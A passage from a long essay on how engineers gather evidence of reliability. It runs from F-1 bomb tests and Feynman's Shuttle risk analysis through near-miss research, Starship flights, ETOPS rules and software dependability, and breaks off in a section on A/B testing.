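A smooth run did not prove that an injector was safe, because there might have been no disturbance large enough to start a wave. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 3,000 clean runs to show that instability began by chance in no more than one run in a thousand. Rocketdyne saved time by causing disturbances deliberately.

The standard test used a powder charge of 13.5 grains, less than a gram, mounted in the side of the chamber. The charge usually exploded within a second of the engine reaching full thrust and produced an initial pressure disturbance about as large as the chamber's average pressure. Engineers then measured how long the oscillation took to die out. With the three injectors the project started with, an oscillation continued until somebody shut off the propellants.

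Baffles made the waves less destructive, but at first a baffled injector was also more likely to become unstable by itself. Changes to the passages behind the injector's face made this spontaneous instability less common but didn't help the engine recover from a bomb. Wider fuel holes did help it recover, because they moved the burning farther from the injector's face, and the waves had their strongest effect near the face. The same amount of fuel moves more slowly through wider holes and forms larger drops, which take longer to evaporate and so travel farther before they burn.

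| Baffled injector | Diameter of fuel holes (mm) | Speed of fuel (m/s) | Average time for the disturbance to die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 076, original | 4.04 | 46.2 | did not die out |
| Unit 076, first change | 7.14 | 16.0 | 420 milliseconds |
| Unit 076, second change | 8.89 | 11.2 | 200 milliseconds |
| Unit X007, basis of the design chosen in June 1963 | 5.79 | 23.1 | 183 milliseconds |

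Recovery times varied widely around these averages, from 10 to 530 milliseconds with the last injector in the table. Wider holes also reduced performance and produced a new, slower kind of surge. Another remedy, a sloping ring around the edge of the injector, stopped every disturbance within 20 milliseconds but cut combustion efficiency to 89 per cent, compared with about 93 per cent for a baffled injector without the ring.

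The engineers kept adjusting the speed and angle of the jets and the flow of fuel along the chamber wall. In July 1964 Rocketdyne received a further contract for $22 million, partly to speed up this work. According to Curious Droid, a site about the history of spaceflight, the oscillations eventually died out within 100 milliseconds.

According to NASA, 65 F-1 engines flew on 13 Saturn V flights between 1967 and 1973, and no engine had trouble with instability. By the rule of three, 65 successes are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly one in twenty. The bomb tests are better evidence because they created disturbances that might seldom occur in flight and showed that an engine could recover from them. They are convincing only for disturbances similar to those the bombs caused, but Rocketdyne had made those disturbances very large.

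Rocketdyne also tested parts, running the gas generator and the pump separately in 1960 and filming burning sprays through the transparent walls of a small, flat chamber. The chamber was useful for testing ideas but could not reproduce combustion in the F-1. Leonard Bostwick, an engine manager at Marshall, thought each stage of a programme would reveal its own kind of fault. Some faults would appear only on real missions, because no test stand could imitate all the conditions of a flight.

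### An engine assembled too soon

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, examined the three main engines as well as the boosters in an appendix to its report. The engines had worked perfectly that day, but he wanted to know whether NASA had treated their faults the same way it had treated the boosters'.

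In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman describes the usual way to develop an aircraft engine. Engineers first learn the limits of the materials, then design and test parts such as bearings, and finally assemble a complete engine. Changes are fairly cheap in the early stages. By the time the whole engine runs, the engineers have dealt with most of the serious problems and can usually isolate the rest.

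NASA and Rocketdyne designed the Shuttle's main engine and put it together all at once, with relatively little study of its materials and components. Cracks then appeared in the turbine blades of the oxygen pump. They might have come from flaws in the metal, the effect of oxygen on it, the heat of starting and stopping, or vibration at certain speeds. To find out, engineers needed to know how quickly a crack grew and what power level made it grow faster, but risking a complete engine to learn this was extremely expensive. Even a simple fix, such as reshaping the turbine's housing, might require redesigning the engine.

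The F-1 shows a limit to Feynman's advice, since its instability depended on the size of the chamber and would not have appeared in tests of small parts. But Rocketdyne could still study it in a rough thrust chamber instead of a finished engine. Whittle, like the Shuttle engine's designers, had begun with a complete engine, and he spent years working on combustion as a result.

The Shuttle engine was designed to last for 55 missions, but mechanics had been replacing its high-pressure fuel pump every three or four missions' worth of running and its oxygen pump every five or six. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in about 250,000 seconds of operation. Thirteen failures came in the first half of that time and three in the second, so reliability had clearly improved somewhat. Feynman thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission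 used each engine for about 500 seconds, which made the chance 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Allowing for failures that would not destroy the Shuttle, he would not put the risk to a whole mission from unknown faults below 1 in 500, and known faults added to that risk.

Other estimates of the risk from the engines differed enormously. NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000, engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, at 1 in 10,000, and engineers at Marshall at 1 in 300. An independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. The engineers disagreed with one another as well as with the managers.

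### How a limit moved

Feynman also traced how NASA had relaxed its rules for approving parts for flight. NASA seems to have originally followed a Federal Aviation Administration practice that required two sample engines to each run without failure for twice the time NASA wanted to approve. Mechanics replaced parts so often that few engines stayed the same for long, so NASA began applying the rule to components. Inspectors then found cracks in the turbine blades of the high-pressure fuel pump, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power.

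NASA limited all such blades to 1,375 seconds of use. Officials defended the limit by pointing to a turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack. Half of that was 1,900 seconds, so 1,375 seemed cautious. Feynman objected that two other turbines had run at least as long and had 17 cracked blades between them. The new limit also removed the twofold margin, because inspectors had found a crack in blades that had run for 1,375 seconds. They had last checked those blades at 1,100 seconds, so the crack could have formed at any time in between. Later experiments produced cracks after 1,150 seconds.

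Officials then argued that only a broken blade, not a cracked one, should count as a failure. By this definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman accepted that the argument might be correct, since three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with cracked blades and none had broken. But he objected that nobody knew enough about how the cracks grew to be sure. He also reported that a new shape and coating seemed to have stopped the cracking.

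In 135 Shuttle missions, the last of them in 2011, no main engine caused the loss of a Shuttle, and one shut down early in flight only once, in 1985, after temperature sensors failed. This record does not confirm the managers' figure. If the engines had destroyed one Shuttle in every 500 flights, the chance of 135 missions without such a loss would still have been 76 per cent. At 1 in 100, it would have been 26 per cent. NASA also improved the engines over time, eventually replacing both high-pressure pumps with new designs, so the later missions are only indirect evidence about the engine that Feynman examined.

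### The booster seals

Morton Thiokol built the Shuttle's boosters in steel segments and sealed each joint between them with two rubber O-rings to keep the burning gas inside. After some flights, engineers found problems that the design did not allow for. Hot gas had burned away part of a ring, which they called erosion, or had leaked past a ring and left soot, which they called blow-by.

The first erosion appeared on the second Shuttle flight, in November 1981. Erosion or blow-by affected the joints between segments on three flights in 1984, two in 1985 and one in early January 1986. That made seven of the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA had recovered. Joints near the nozzles were also damaged. Each safe return gave officials another success to cite when they approved the next launch.

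For example, engineers had to decide whether Challenger was safe to fly after a flight in January 1985 had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials spoke of a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge. If a beam cracks one-third of the way through under a load it was supposed to carry, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The margin was meant for unexpected loads and flaws, and the erosion was itself unexpected.

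Engineers had also fitted a formula to data on a similar material to predict how much rubber the gas would remove. Feynman pointed out that the data points ranged from half to twice the formula's values. That scatter alone made erosion twice as deep as predicted quite possible. There were other uncertainties too, such as the strength of a jet of gas that had forced its way through the joint's putty. Blow-by also showed that a ring could leak without eroding all the way through.

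On the evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers argued that cold would stiffen the rings and recommended waiting. NASA questioned their evidence, because damage had occurred on flights with joints as cold as 53 degrees Fahrenheit and as warm as 75. The link between cold and damage would have been much clearer if both sides had also looked at the flights without damage. All four flights with joints below 65 degrees had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. Challenger took off at 36 degrees, about 15 degrees colder than any earlier launch.

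Even then, the flight might have been another near miss. Photographs show smoke coming from the joint at launch and stopping after 2.7 seconds. Thiokol's later tests showed that solid residue from the burning fuel could have plugged the leak. About 37 seconds into the flight, strong gusts hit the Shuttle while it was manoeuvring and put new loads on the damaged joint. If the plug had lasted until the boosters burned out, officials would probably have counted the flight as a success.

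### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lower ones from management. At 1 in 100,000, Feynman observed, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. A range safety officer had examined nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable if the first flights of new designs were left out. He thought special care might get the rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably beyond the technology. These rates were for a single rocket, and the Shuttle had two boosters, which doubled its risk from booster failure.

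NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew. Because the Shuttle did, they wrote, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Crewed rockets get better parts and more inspection, so they can be expected to fail less often, but the officials had no evidence for an improvement of more than a thousandfold. Before the Challenger accident, Shuttles had returned safely 24 times. By the rule of three, that record could exclude only failure rates above about 12 per cent.

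The Shuttle's full history supports the engineers' estimate of the risk. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68, with the second loss, Columbia, in 2003. If the true risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 39 per cent. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been roughly one in a million. Towards the end of the programme, NASA analysts retrospectively estimated the risk at roughly 1 in 10 for the earliest flights and 1 in 90 for the last.

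### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of how NASA came to accept damaged seals. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that engineers and managers mostly followed the rules, rejecting the popular story that managers had knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. When engineers and managers found unexpected damage, they analysed it, decided that the risk was acceptable and flew again. The accepted damage then became the standard against which they judged the next case. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. It happens gradually, and the people involved may never notice that they are lowering their standards.

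Charles Perrow, another sociologist who studied accidents, objected that Vaughan had attributed to culture what was better explained by power. The engineers had advised against launching rather than accept the risk as normal, and Thiokol's managers withdrew that advice only after NASA challenged it. According to Vice's *How Mistakes Were Made*, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so his boss, Joe Kilminster, signed it. Others blame poor communication. They argue that NASA's managers had the numbers but did not understand the danger they indicated, and that a simple demonstration with a ring in freezing water might have persuaded them.

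These explanations fit different periods. Vaughan's is persuasive for the years of successful flights, particularly because the limit on the engine's turbine blades drifted in much the same way in another part of the programme. It explains less about the final evening, when the people who saw the danger had less authority than those who wanted to launch.

### Learning from luck

Vaughan studied one organisation, so her account can't show how commonly people misread near misses. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, ran an experiment in which students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. The manager with the near miss got about the same ratings as the successful one, and both sets of ratings differed significantly from those of the manager who had failed.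 So participants judged the decisions by an outcome that had depended partly on luck.

Dillon and Tinsley's second set of experiments tested whether near misses affect what people do next. Participants read about the risk of a failure, and one group's material ended with a paragraph about earlier near misses. The other group read the same material without that paragraph, according to the paper's supplement. In another task, participants made daily operating decisions for a vehicle whose wheels might be damaged, with payoffs for the students. People who knew about the near misses chose the riskier option more often.

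Dillon and Tinsley found that near misses made people feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. They had considered whether participants were reasoning properly, since a system that has survived trouble may be tougher than it first seemed, but the finding suggests that participants' feelings changed more than their calculations. A manager can therefore quote the correct odds and still act as though they were better.

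Near misses do not always reassure people. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, examined when a near miss leads to complacency and when it leads to action, with examples that included hurricanes and a storm approaching an oil rig. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace safety specialists, explains that people take fewer precautions after a near miss they see as proof of resilience, but not after one that shows them how vulnerable they are. Erosion had removed one-third of the O-ring's radius, which could support either reading, but NASA's officials emphasised the two-thirds that remained.

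BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a later study of NASA, co-written by the management researcher Peter Madsen, which found that staff recognised more near misses when leaders stressed a project's importance and put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency. The NASA paper *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History* points out that launch statistics can make a programme with several near misses look more reliable than a consistently healthy one that had a single unusual failure.

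### Do failures teach more than successes?

Madsen's earlier study with Vinit Desai, *Failing to Learn* (2010), examined whether organisations across the launch industry improve because of their successes or their failures. The data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Madsen and Desai used logistic regression, a statistical model, to estimate how past experience changes the odds that the next launch will fail. They found that organisations with past failures were less likely to fail later than those with none on record.

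Their model also allowed the benefit of experience to fade. After a year, organisations retained 89 per cent of what they had learned from failures but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from successes. If those rates stayed constant, after five years they would retain about 56 per cent of what they had learned from failures and less than 1 per cent of what they had learned from successes. The researchers measured learning as an improvement in the odds of success, inferred from launch records, and did not test what anybody remembered.

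One reason for the difference is that people respond less to near misses than to disasters. When Atlantis lost a piece of insulating foam during a launch in 2002, NASA investigated only minimally because the mission had succeeded. Foam then struck Columbia during its launch in January 2003 and led to the deaths of its seven crew members. This time investigators examined 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. The Atlantis launch had revealed the foam problem without any loss of life, but NASA acted on it only after the Columbia disaster.

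However, some of the improvement after failures may come from selection. The Space Review puts the chance of failure for new companies' rockets at 57 per cent on their second flights and 33 per cent on their third. It attributes the fall as much to firms that did not survive the second launch as to learning by the others. Madsen and Desai's model estimates a link between experience and later results, but their study is observational and cannot completely rule out selection. The study also does not recommend failure as a policy. Even if engineers learn a lasting lesson from a crash, it may still cost far more than a ground test from which they would have learned the same thing.

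### Starship

NASA put a crew aboard the Shuttle on its first flight, so it could not plan to learn by losing a Shuttle. SpaceX, a private company, has flown prototypes of its Starship rocket without a crew and treats their loss as part of development. Starship has a booster with 33 engines and an upper stage with six, and SpaceX intends to reuse both.

Starship made its first eleven full flights between April 2023 and October 2025. The upper stage came down under control in the sea on five of them, and SpaceX lost it earlier on the other six. The company caught the returning booster in the arms of the launch tower on three flights.

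Starship's early flights exposed faults quickly. On the first, the exhaust tore up the concrete under the launch pad, several engines failed, and the rocket took far too long to break up after its destruct charges fired. SpaceX installed a water-cooled steel plate under the pad and strengthened the destruct system. It also lost the upper stages on the next two flights, but on the fourth, in June 2024, both stages reached the water under control.

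The improvement did not last. In January 2025 SpaceX flew a redesigned upper stage, and vibrations several times stronger than those in ground tests apparently caused leaks and a fire. SpaceX made changes, but in March the next upper stage failed at almost the same point in the flight. The company attributed that failure to a different cause, a fault in an engine. It lost a third upper stage in May, and another exploded on a test stand in June. The flights in August and October succeeded. The earlier successes were only partial evidence that the redesigned stage would work, because they had tested a different design.

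These losses also affected people outside the company. The first launch scattered debris around the site in Texas and covered a nearby town in dust. In January 2025 pieces of the upper stage fell around the Turks and Caicos Islands, and airliners had to divert or wait. The loss in March disrupted about 240 flights, according to the Federal Aviation Administration. No serious injuries are known, but safety depended partly on how quickly controllers could clear the airspace.

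Supporters of SpaceX's method argue that flying early is cheaper than trying to find every fault on the ground. They often compare it with NASA's Space Launch System, which succeeded on its first flight in 2022. But NASA's inspector general expected each of that system's first four launches to cost $4.1 billion, including the crew capsule and ground systems. Critics reply that losing three upper stages in a row is a sign of too little ground testing, and that the delays hold back NASA's plans to land astronauts on the Moon with a version of Starship.

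The comparison is difficult because the two rockets were at different stages of development. The Space Launch System sent a capsule around the Moon on its first flight, whereas none of Starship's first eleven flights put a working satellite into orbit. The Saturn V is a better guide to what ground testing can achieve. None of its F-1 engines became unstable in flight, but achieving this took about 3,200 full-scale tests and a government willing to pay for them. SpaceX's own spending also leaves out some of the costs of its method, because when a rocket breaks up over a busy air route, airlines pay for extra fuel and passengers are delayed.

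## Twin-engine airliners over oceans: relaxing a rule in steps

Regulators tightened their rules after the Comet crashes, but between 1977 and 2007 the Federal Aviation Administration loosened one in steps as engines became more reliable. The rule had kept twin-engine airliners within an hour's flight of an airport. The longer flights became known as ETOPS, from "extended-range twin-engine operations".

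### An hour from an airport

The rule began in 1936, when American airlines had to show that there were usable landing fields at least every 100 miles along a route. By 1953 the limit for twins was an hour's flying from a usable field with one engine stopped. *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985), the FAA circular that set out the first general procedure for exceptions, notes that the rule developed in the era of piston engines, which were much less reliable than jets. For years the limit hardly mattered because most twin-engine jets could not carry a useful load across an ocean, but by the early 1980s some new ones could.

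The FAA let twin-engine airliners fly up to 75 minutes from a diversion airport in the Caribbean in 1977, then raised the limit to 120 minutes in June 1985 and 180 minutes in December 1988. The 180-minute limit let twins reach most of the world outside the polar regions, according to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the rule that replaced these special permissions. In 2000 the FAA added a 207-minute limit for the North Pacific, but only when weather or airport conditions ruled out a normal 180-minute flight. The 2007 rule allowed still longer diversions in certain areas.

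### Two shutdowns on one flight

The main danger in a long diversion is that the second engine stops before the aircraft lands. In 1985 the FAA wanted the chance of losing both engines from independent causes to be no more than one in 100 million per hour. The 1988 circular used shutdown rates for single engines, about 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours for 120-minute diversions and 0.02 for 180-minute diversions. A twin accumulates two engine-hours in every hour of flight.

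Let r be the shutdown rate per engine-hour, T the length of the flight in hours and D the length of the diversion. Either engine may stop first, so the chance that one does is about 2 × r × T. The other must then stop during the diversion, which has a chance of about r × D. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is

2 × r × T × r × D = 2 × r² × T × D.

The table applies this to an eight-hour flight. Its last row uses the rate that airlines had achieved by 2007.

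| Diversion | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance that one engine stops | Chance that the other stops during the diversion | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 12.5 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 3,100 | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 52 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 6,250 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 208 million |

Averaged over eight hours, the figure in the first row is one in 100 million per hour, the same as the 1985 limit. The calculation assumes that the aircraft is always at its greatest distance from an airport, which overstates the risk. It also assumes that the second engine has the same failure rate as the first, which understates the risk because the second engine has to work harder after the first fails.

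Because the formula contains the square of r, reliability matters more than distance. An engine that stopped ten times as often as the 0.05 standard would make a double failure a hundred times as likely, at one in 125,000 flights with a two-hour diversion. A strict limit therefore made sense for unreliable engines. At a rate of 0.02, the 1985 limit on risk would have allowed a diversion of 12½ hours, but the FAA allowed only three. It used most of the improvement in engines to lower the risk and only a small part to lengthen routes.

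### Counting single shutdowns

Nobody could have tested directly for a double failure this rare. Before assessing a combination of aircraft and engine, the FAA normally wanted 250,000 engine-hours of service, or 125,000 flight hours for a twin. If no aircraft lost both engines in that time, engineers using the rule of three could rule out only rates above about one in 42,000 per hour, which is 2,400 times the limit. But at 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, there would have been about twelve single-engine shutdowns, enough for a rough estimate of their rate.

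The shutdown of one engine is a precursor to losing both, and it is much more common. Defense Daily, a trade publication, calculated that at a shutdown rate of 0.01, an engine stops about once in 6,200 eight-hour flights, or roughly once a week if airlines make 1,000 such flights a day. By the formula above, with the same number of flights, the other engine would also fail independently during a three-hour diversion only about once in 570 years.

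Airlines could gather this evidence on ordinary routes, where a stopped engine usually meant an unplanned landing at a nearby airport. The FAA counted shutdowns on every aircraft of the type worldwide, whether or not it flew over oceans. An airline also normally needed a year's experience with the aircraft before it could fly 120 minutes from an airport, and another year at 120 minutes before it could fly 180.

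Approval required more than a low shutdown rate. FAA specialists examined the cause of each significant failure and listed the modifications and inspections needed to prevent another. The aircraft had to have at least three independent sources of electricity, and its cargo fire protection had to last 15 minutes longer than the longest diversion. Airlines also had to plan their fuel as if an engine and the cabin pressure would fail together at the worst point of the route.

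Manufacturers and airlines had to keep reporting after approval. In 1985 the FAA asked about engines that had lost thrust or that pilots had throttled back, as well as those they had shut down. This made it harder to improve the figures by redefining failure, the way NASA officials did when they argued that cracked turbine blades should not count. Continental and United later objected that the proposed definition of a shutdown would include some events in which the crew had not shut the engine down.

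The FAA could also withdraw its approval, but it had to decide how much a single bad year should count. In its example, an airline with 100 twins flying ten hours a day could have seven shutdowns in a year and stay below a rate of 0.01. For an airline with ten such aircraft, one shutdown would raise the rate to 0.014 and keep it above the limit for a year. The FAA therefore promised not to revoke an airline's approval solely because its rate was high. If it found a common fault in the airline's procedures, it could shorten the permitted diversion or revoke the approval until the airline corrected the fault.

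### The same mistake on every engine

Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the engines fail independently, and a maintenance mistake repeated on every engine can make them fail together. In May 1983 an Eastern Air Lines TriStar took off from Miami after mechanics had replaced a part in the oil system of each of its three engines and left off the rubber seals. The oil leaked out, the crew shut down one engine, and the other two then stopped over the sea. The crew restarted the first engine and landed at Miami with nobody hurt.

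Even if few shutdowns come from a fault that affects both engines, those few can account for most of the risk of losing both. Suppose one shutdown in 1,000 comes from a fault that will also stop the other engine. At 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, the chance of a shutdown on an eight-hour flight is 1 in 6,250, so the chance of losing both engines to such a fault is 1 in 6.25 million. That is 33 times the chance of two independent failures in the table. Halving the shutdown rate would cut the risk of two independent failures to a quarter, but it would only halve the risk from a shared fault.

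The 1988 circular therefore called for special procedures for maintenance on both engines. Under the 2007 rule, an airline generally may not work on the same critical system of both engines during one maintenance visit if a mistake could make that system fail. If this is unavoidable, a different technician must work on each engine, or a second qualified person must directly supervise. Somebody must also test the result. In 1985, the FAA had already asked airlines to correct the cause of a shutdown before sending the aircraft on another extended flight, and sometimes to confirm the repair with a flight closer to airports.

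Engines can also fail together because they share a fuel supply. In 1983 an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel over Canada because staff had loaded too little, and it glided to a former air base at Gimli. In August 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic when fuel began leaking at one engine. The crew did not recognise the leak and fed the leaking side with fuel from the other. Both engines stopped, and the aircraft glided to the Azores. The FAA wrote that "we were extremely lucky" both aircraft landed safely, and it used the two cases to justify a new low-fuel warning.

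### The objections

Pilots joked that ETOPS stood for "engines turn or passengers swim". J. Lynn Helms, who headed the FAA in the early 1980s, reportedly told Boeing that it would be "a cold day in hell" before he let twin-engine airliners fly long routes over water.

The later record largely answers the objection that engines were too unreliable. Before 1985 the FAA thought 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours was the best the industry could achieve, but rates later fell to 0.01 or less. Over the same period, ETOPS traffic grew from fewer than 1,000 flights a month to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. No airliner is known to have crashed on an ETOPS flight because its two engines failed independently. This clean record is weaker evidence than the shutdown rates, because even twenty years without such a crash at 1,000 flights a day would only put the risk below about one in 2.4 million per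 flight. The shutdown rates support a much lower estimate, but only for the risk of independent failures.

A second dispute concerned the Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995 with approval for 180 minutes and no record on shorter routes. In place of such a record, the FAA had required Boeing to show that the new design was free of the faults found in earlier aircraft, put it through demanding ground and flight tests, and report and fix any problems. European regulators wanted airlines to fly the 777 for a year at 120 minutes first.

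In January 2008, ice in the fuel system of a British Airways 777 arriving from Beijing restricted the flow to both engines, and they lost power within seconds of each other. The plane landed short of the runway at Heathrow, and everyone aboard survived. Boeing's tests had not revealed this common-cause failure, but the European precaution would probably not have revealed it either, since the 777 had been in service for more than twelve years by then.

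When the FAA proposed to extend some of the rules to three- and four-engine aircraft, airlines and manufacturers objected that 35 years of experience showed such rules were unnecessary. The FAA replied that flights now crossed more remote regions, while the US military had abandoned diversion airfields such as Adak and Wake Island. Extra engines also do not help when a cabin loses pressure and the aircraft has to descend into thicker air, where it burns more fuel. Boeing calculated that a modern four-engine airliner on a 16-hour route could reach neither its origin nor its destination if the cabin lost pressure between about 7¼ and 12½ hours into the flight. The FAA had the better argument on fuel and diversion airports, because the old record came largely from easier routes. The FAA accepted the airlines' case on engine reliability and did not apply the ETOPS maintenance programme to these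 aircraft.

### Three billion hours

Faulty software in a flight-control computer may give no warning comparable to a stopped engine. American guidance for airliners limits critical systems to one catastrophic failure per billion hours, but it excludes software faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, thought software should not be exempt. They did not consider the limit too strict, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

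By the rule of three, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate this rate with 95 per cent confidence. A thousand computers running day and night on different inputs would take more than 340 years to accumulate those hours. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. For an observer with no other evidence, a program that has run for t hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another t, even if t is a billion.

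Finding and fixing bugs does not shorten the test enough to make it practical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) used data from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs one at a time. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair but on fewer than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. Butler and Finelli assumed that this trend would continue and set a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights for a program handling ten inputs a second. To reach it, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Even the most favourable of the six programs in the experiment would need 45,000 years. Testing brings diminishing returns, as on Duane's curve. A repair can also introduce a new fault and leave the program worse than before.

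Some engineers hoped to copy the redundancy of aircraft engines in software by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the majority output. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, at least two versions will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion runs, or about once in 100 million hours at one run a second. Without independence, the rate could be as high as about once in 100 hours.

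John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that inputs that are difficult for one team are likely to be difficult for another.

A long test can easily miss such shared failures. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers who tested the system for 100 years would probably see no joint failure. If they then assumed that the versions fail independently, they would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 300.

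Regulators have largely relied on other evidence. DO-178, the standard for airliner software, sets no numerical limit for software errors because its drafters did not trust any method of estimating them. Instead, it gives developers guidelines on good practice and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini considered this insufficient, since good practice does not show how often a program will fail. British guidelines for nuclear power avoided the problem by ruling out any assumption that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed a lower risk also had to have separate safety systems.

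In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini concluded that their basic argument still held. Faster computers allowed much longer simulated tests, but engineers then had to ask whether the simulation was realistic and whether they could trust the program that checked the answers. Opinion on DO-178 remained divided. Some engineers defended certification without a number on the grounds that such low failure rates could not feasibly be measured, while Littlewood and Strigini thought regulators should still state how confident they were and why.

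Butler and Finelli predicted that major disasters would become more frequent unless methods of designing and checking critical software changed greatly. Airliners now depend much more on software, yet their accident rate has fallen. But two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responded to faulty sensor readings by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The software followed its specification, so proving that it did would not have prevented the crashes.

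## Online software: thousands of cheap trials, and the CrowdStrike update of 2024

Developers of airliner software look for mistakes before a program flies because a mistake in the air can kill people. Programmers of ordinary software also learned to look early, but mainly to save money. The best-known evidence comes from *Software Engineering Economics*, a 1981 book by the American software engineer Barry Boehm. In data from large projects at IBM, Bell Laboratories and two other companies, correcting a mistake cost about a hundred times as much when the program was delivered as in the first stage of the project. The usual explanation is that one sentence in the requirements, the list of what a program must do, can affect hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of manuals. If late corrections cost this much, it makes sense to plan for months before writing any code.

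Menzies, Nichols and colleagues found in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016) that nearly every later author who repeated the claim relied on Boehm's book or related work. A 2004 report on NASA projects cited nine studies in support, but only Boehm's used real project data, and several of the others were fictitious examples. Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 whose programmers had logged their working time by the minute.

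They didn't find the general rise that Boehm described. The median mistake in the code took 10 minutes to deal with in a code review and 13 in a test of the whole system. For mistakes in the requirements, the median was 13 minutes in an early review and 24 in the system test. The times varied so much that the statistical tests could separate only one group from the rest, the planning mistakes that weren't found until programmers tested individual parts of the code. These took three times as long as those found in the first review.

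The study is good evidence against a universal law but provides little evidence about very large systems. The median team had six people and worked for about two months, and Boehm had also found a much smaller rise in small projects. All the teams used a method that requires careful reviews and was promoted by the institute where two of the researchers worked. The records also stop at delivery. Both sides of the dispute counted the cost of repairs but not any harm that a mistake does to users before it is fixed.

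### Releasing a change in a day

Boehm's programmers used punch cards, and Menzies and colleagues suggest that better tools may have made late corrections cheaper since then. Delivery changed even more for hosted software, which runs on the developer's own computers. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) contrasts Microsoft Office, which had three years between releases, with an engineer at Amazon who found a fault one morning, tested his correction during the day and released it that evening. By the next morning, millions of people had benefited. *Towards Continuous Compounding Effects and Agile Practices in Educational Experimentation* (2021) describes companies moving from a release every six months to several a day once they could run experiments cheaply.

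Several practices make such speed tolerable. Automated tests run a program on prepared inputs and compare the results with the right answers, so a programmer can learn within minutes that a change has broken something. In a staged rollout, engineers release a change to a small group of users first, and to more only if nothing goes wrong. Monitoring software counts errors, crashes and slow pages as they happen. If the counts rise, engineers can roll back the change by restoring the previous version. They usually know where to look for the cause, because they have just changed one small thing.

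Suppose a service has a million users and releases a change to 1,000 of them first. If the change fails for one user in 100, the chance that it affects none of the 1,000 is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so the engineers will almost certainly see the fault. If it fails for one user in 100,000, the first group has a 99 per cent chance of having no trouble, and the full release then harms about ten people. Staged rollout therefore protects well against common failures but hardly at all against rare ones. It also works only if the failure appears before the engineers widen the release.

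### A randomised experiment

A staged rollout can reveal that a change breaks something. Companies run randomised experiments, often called A/B tests, to learn whether a working change is an improvement. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) describes the procedure.

An online shop where 5 per cent of visitors buy something might test a new page that its designers hope will raise this to 5.25 per cent. The designers first choose the measure that will decide the test, here the share of visitors who buy. The site then assigns each visitor at random to the old page or the new one and shows that person the same version on every visit. Only a few per cent see the new page at first, in case it is badly broken. The site then divides visitors equally, because equal groups make it easiest to detect a difference. Both pages run at the same time for at least a week,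 so that the test includes weekdays and a weekend. Analysts then compare the two groups and calculate whether chance could easily explain the gap.

The number of visitors needed in each group is approximately

n = 16 × σ² / Δ²,

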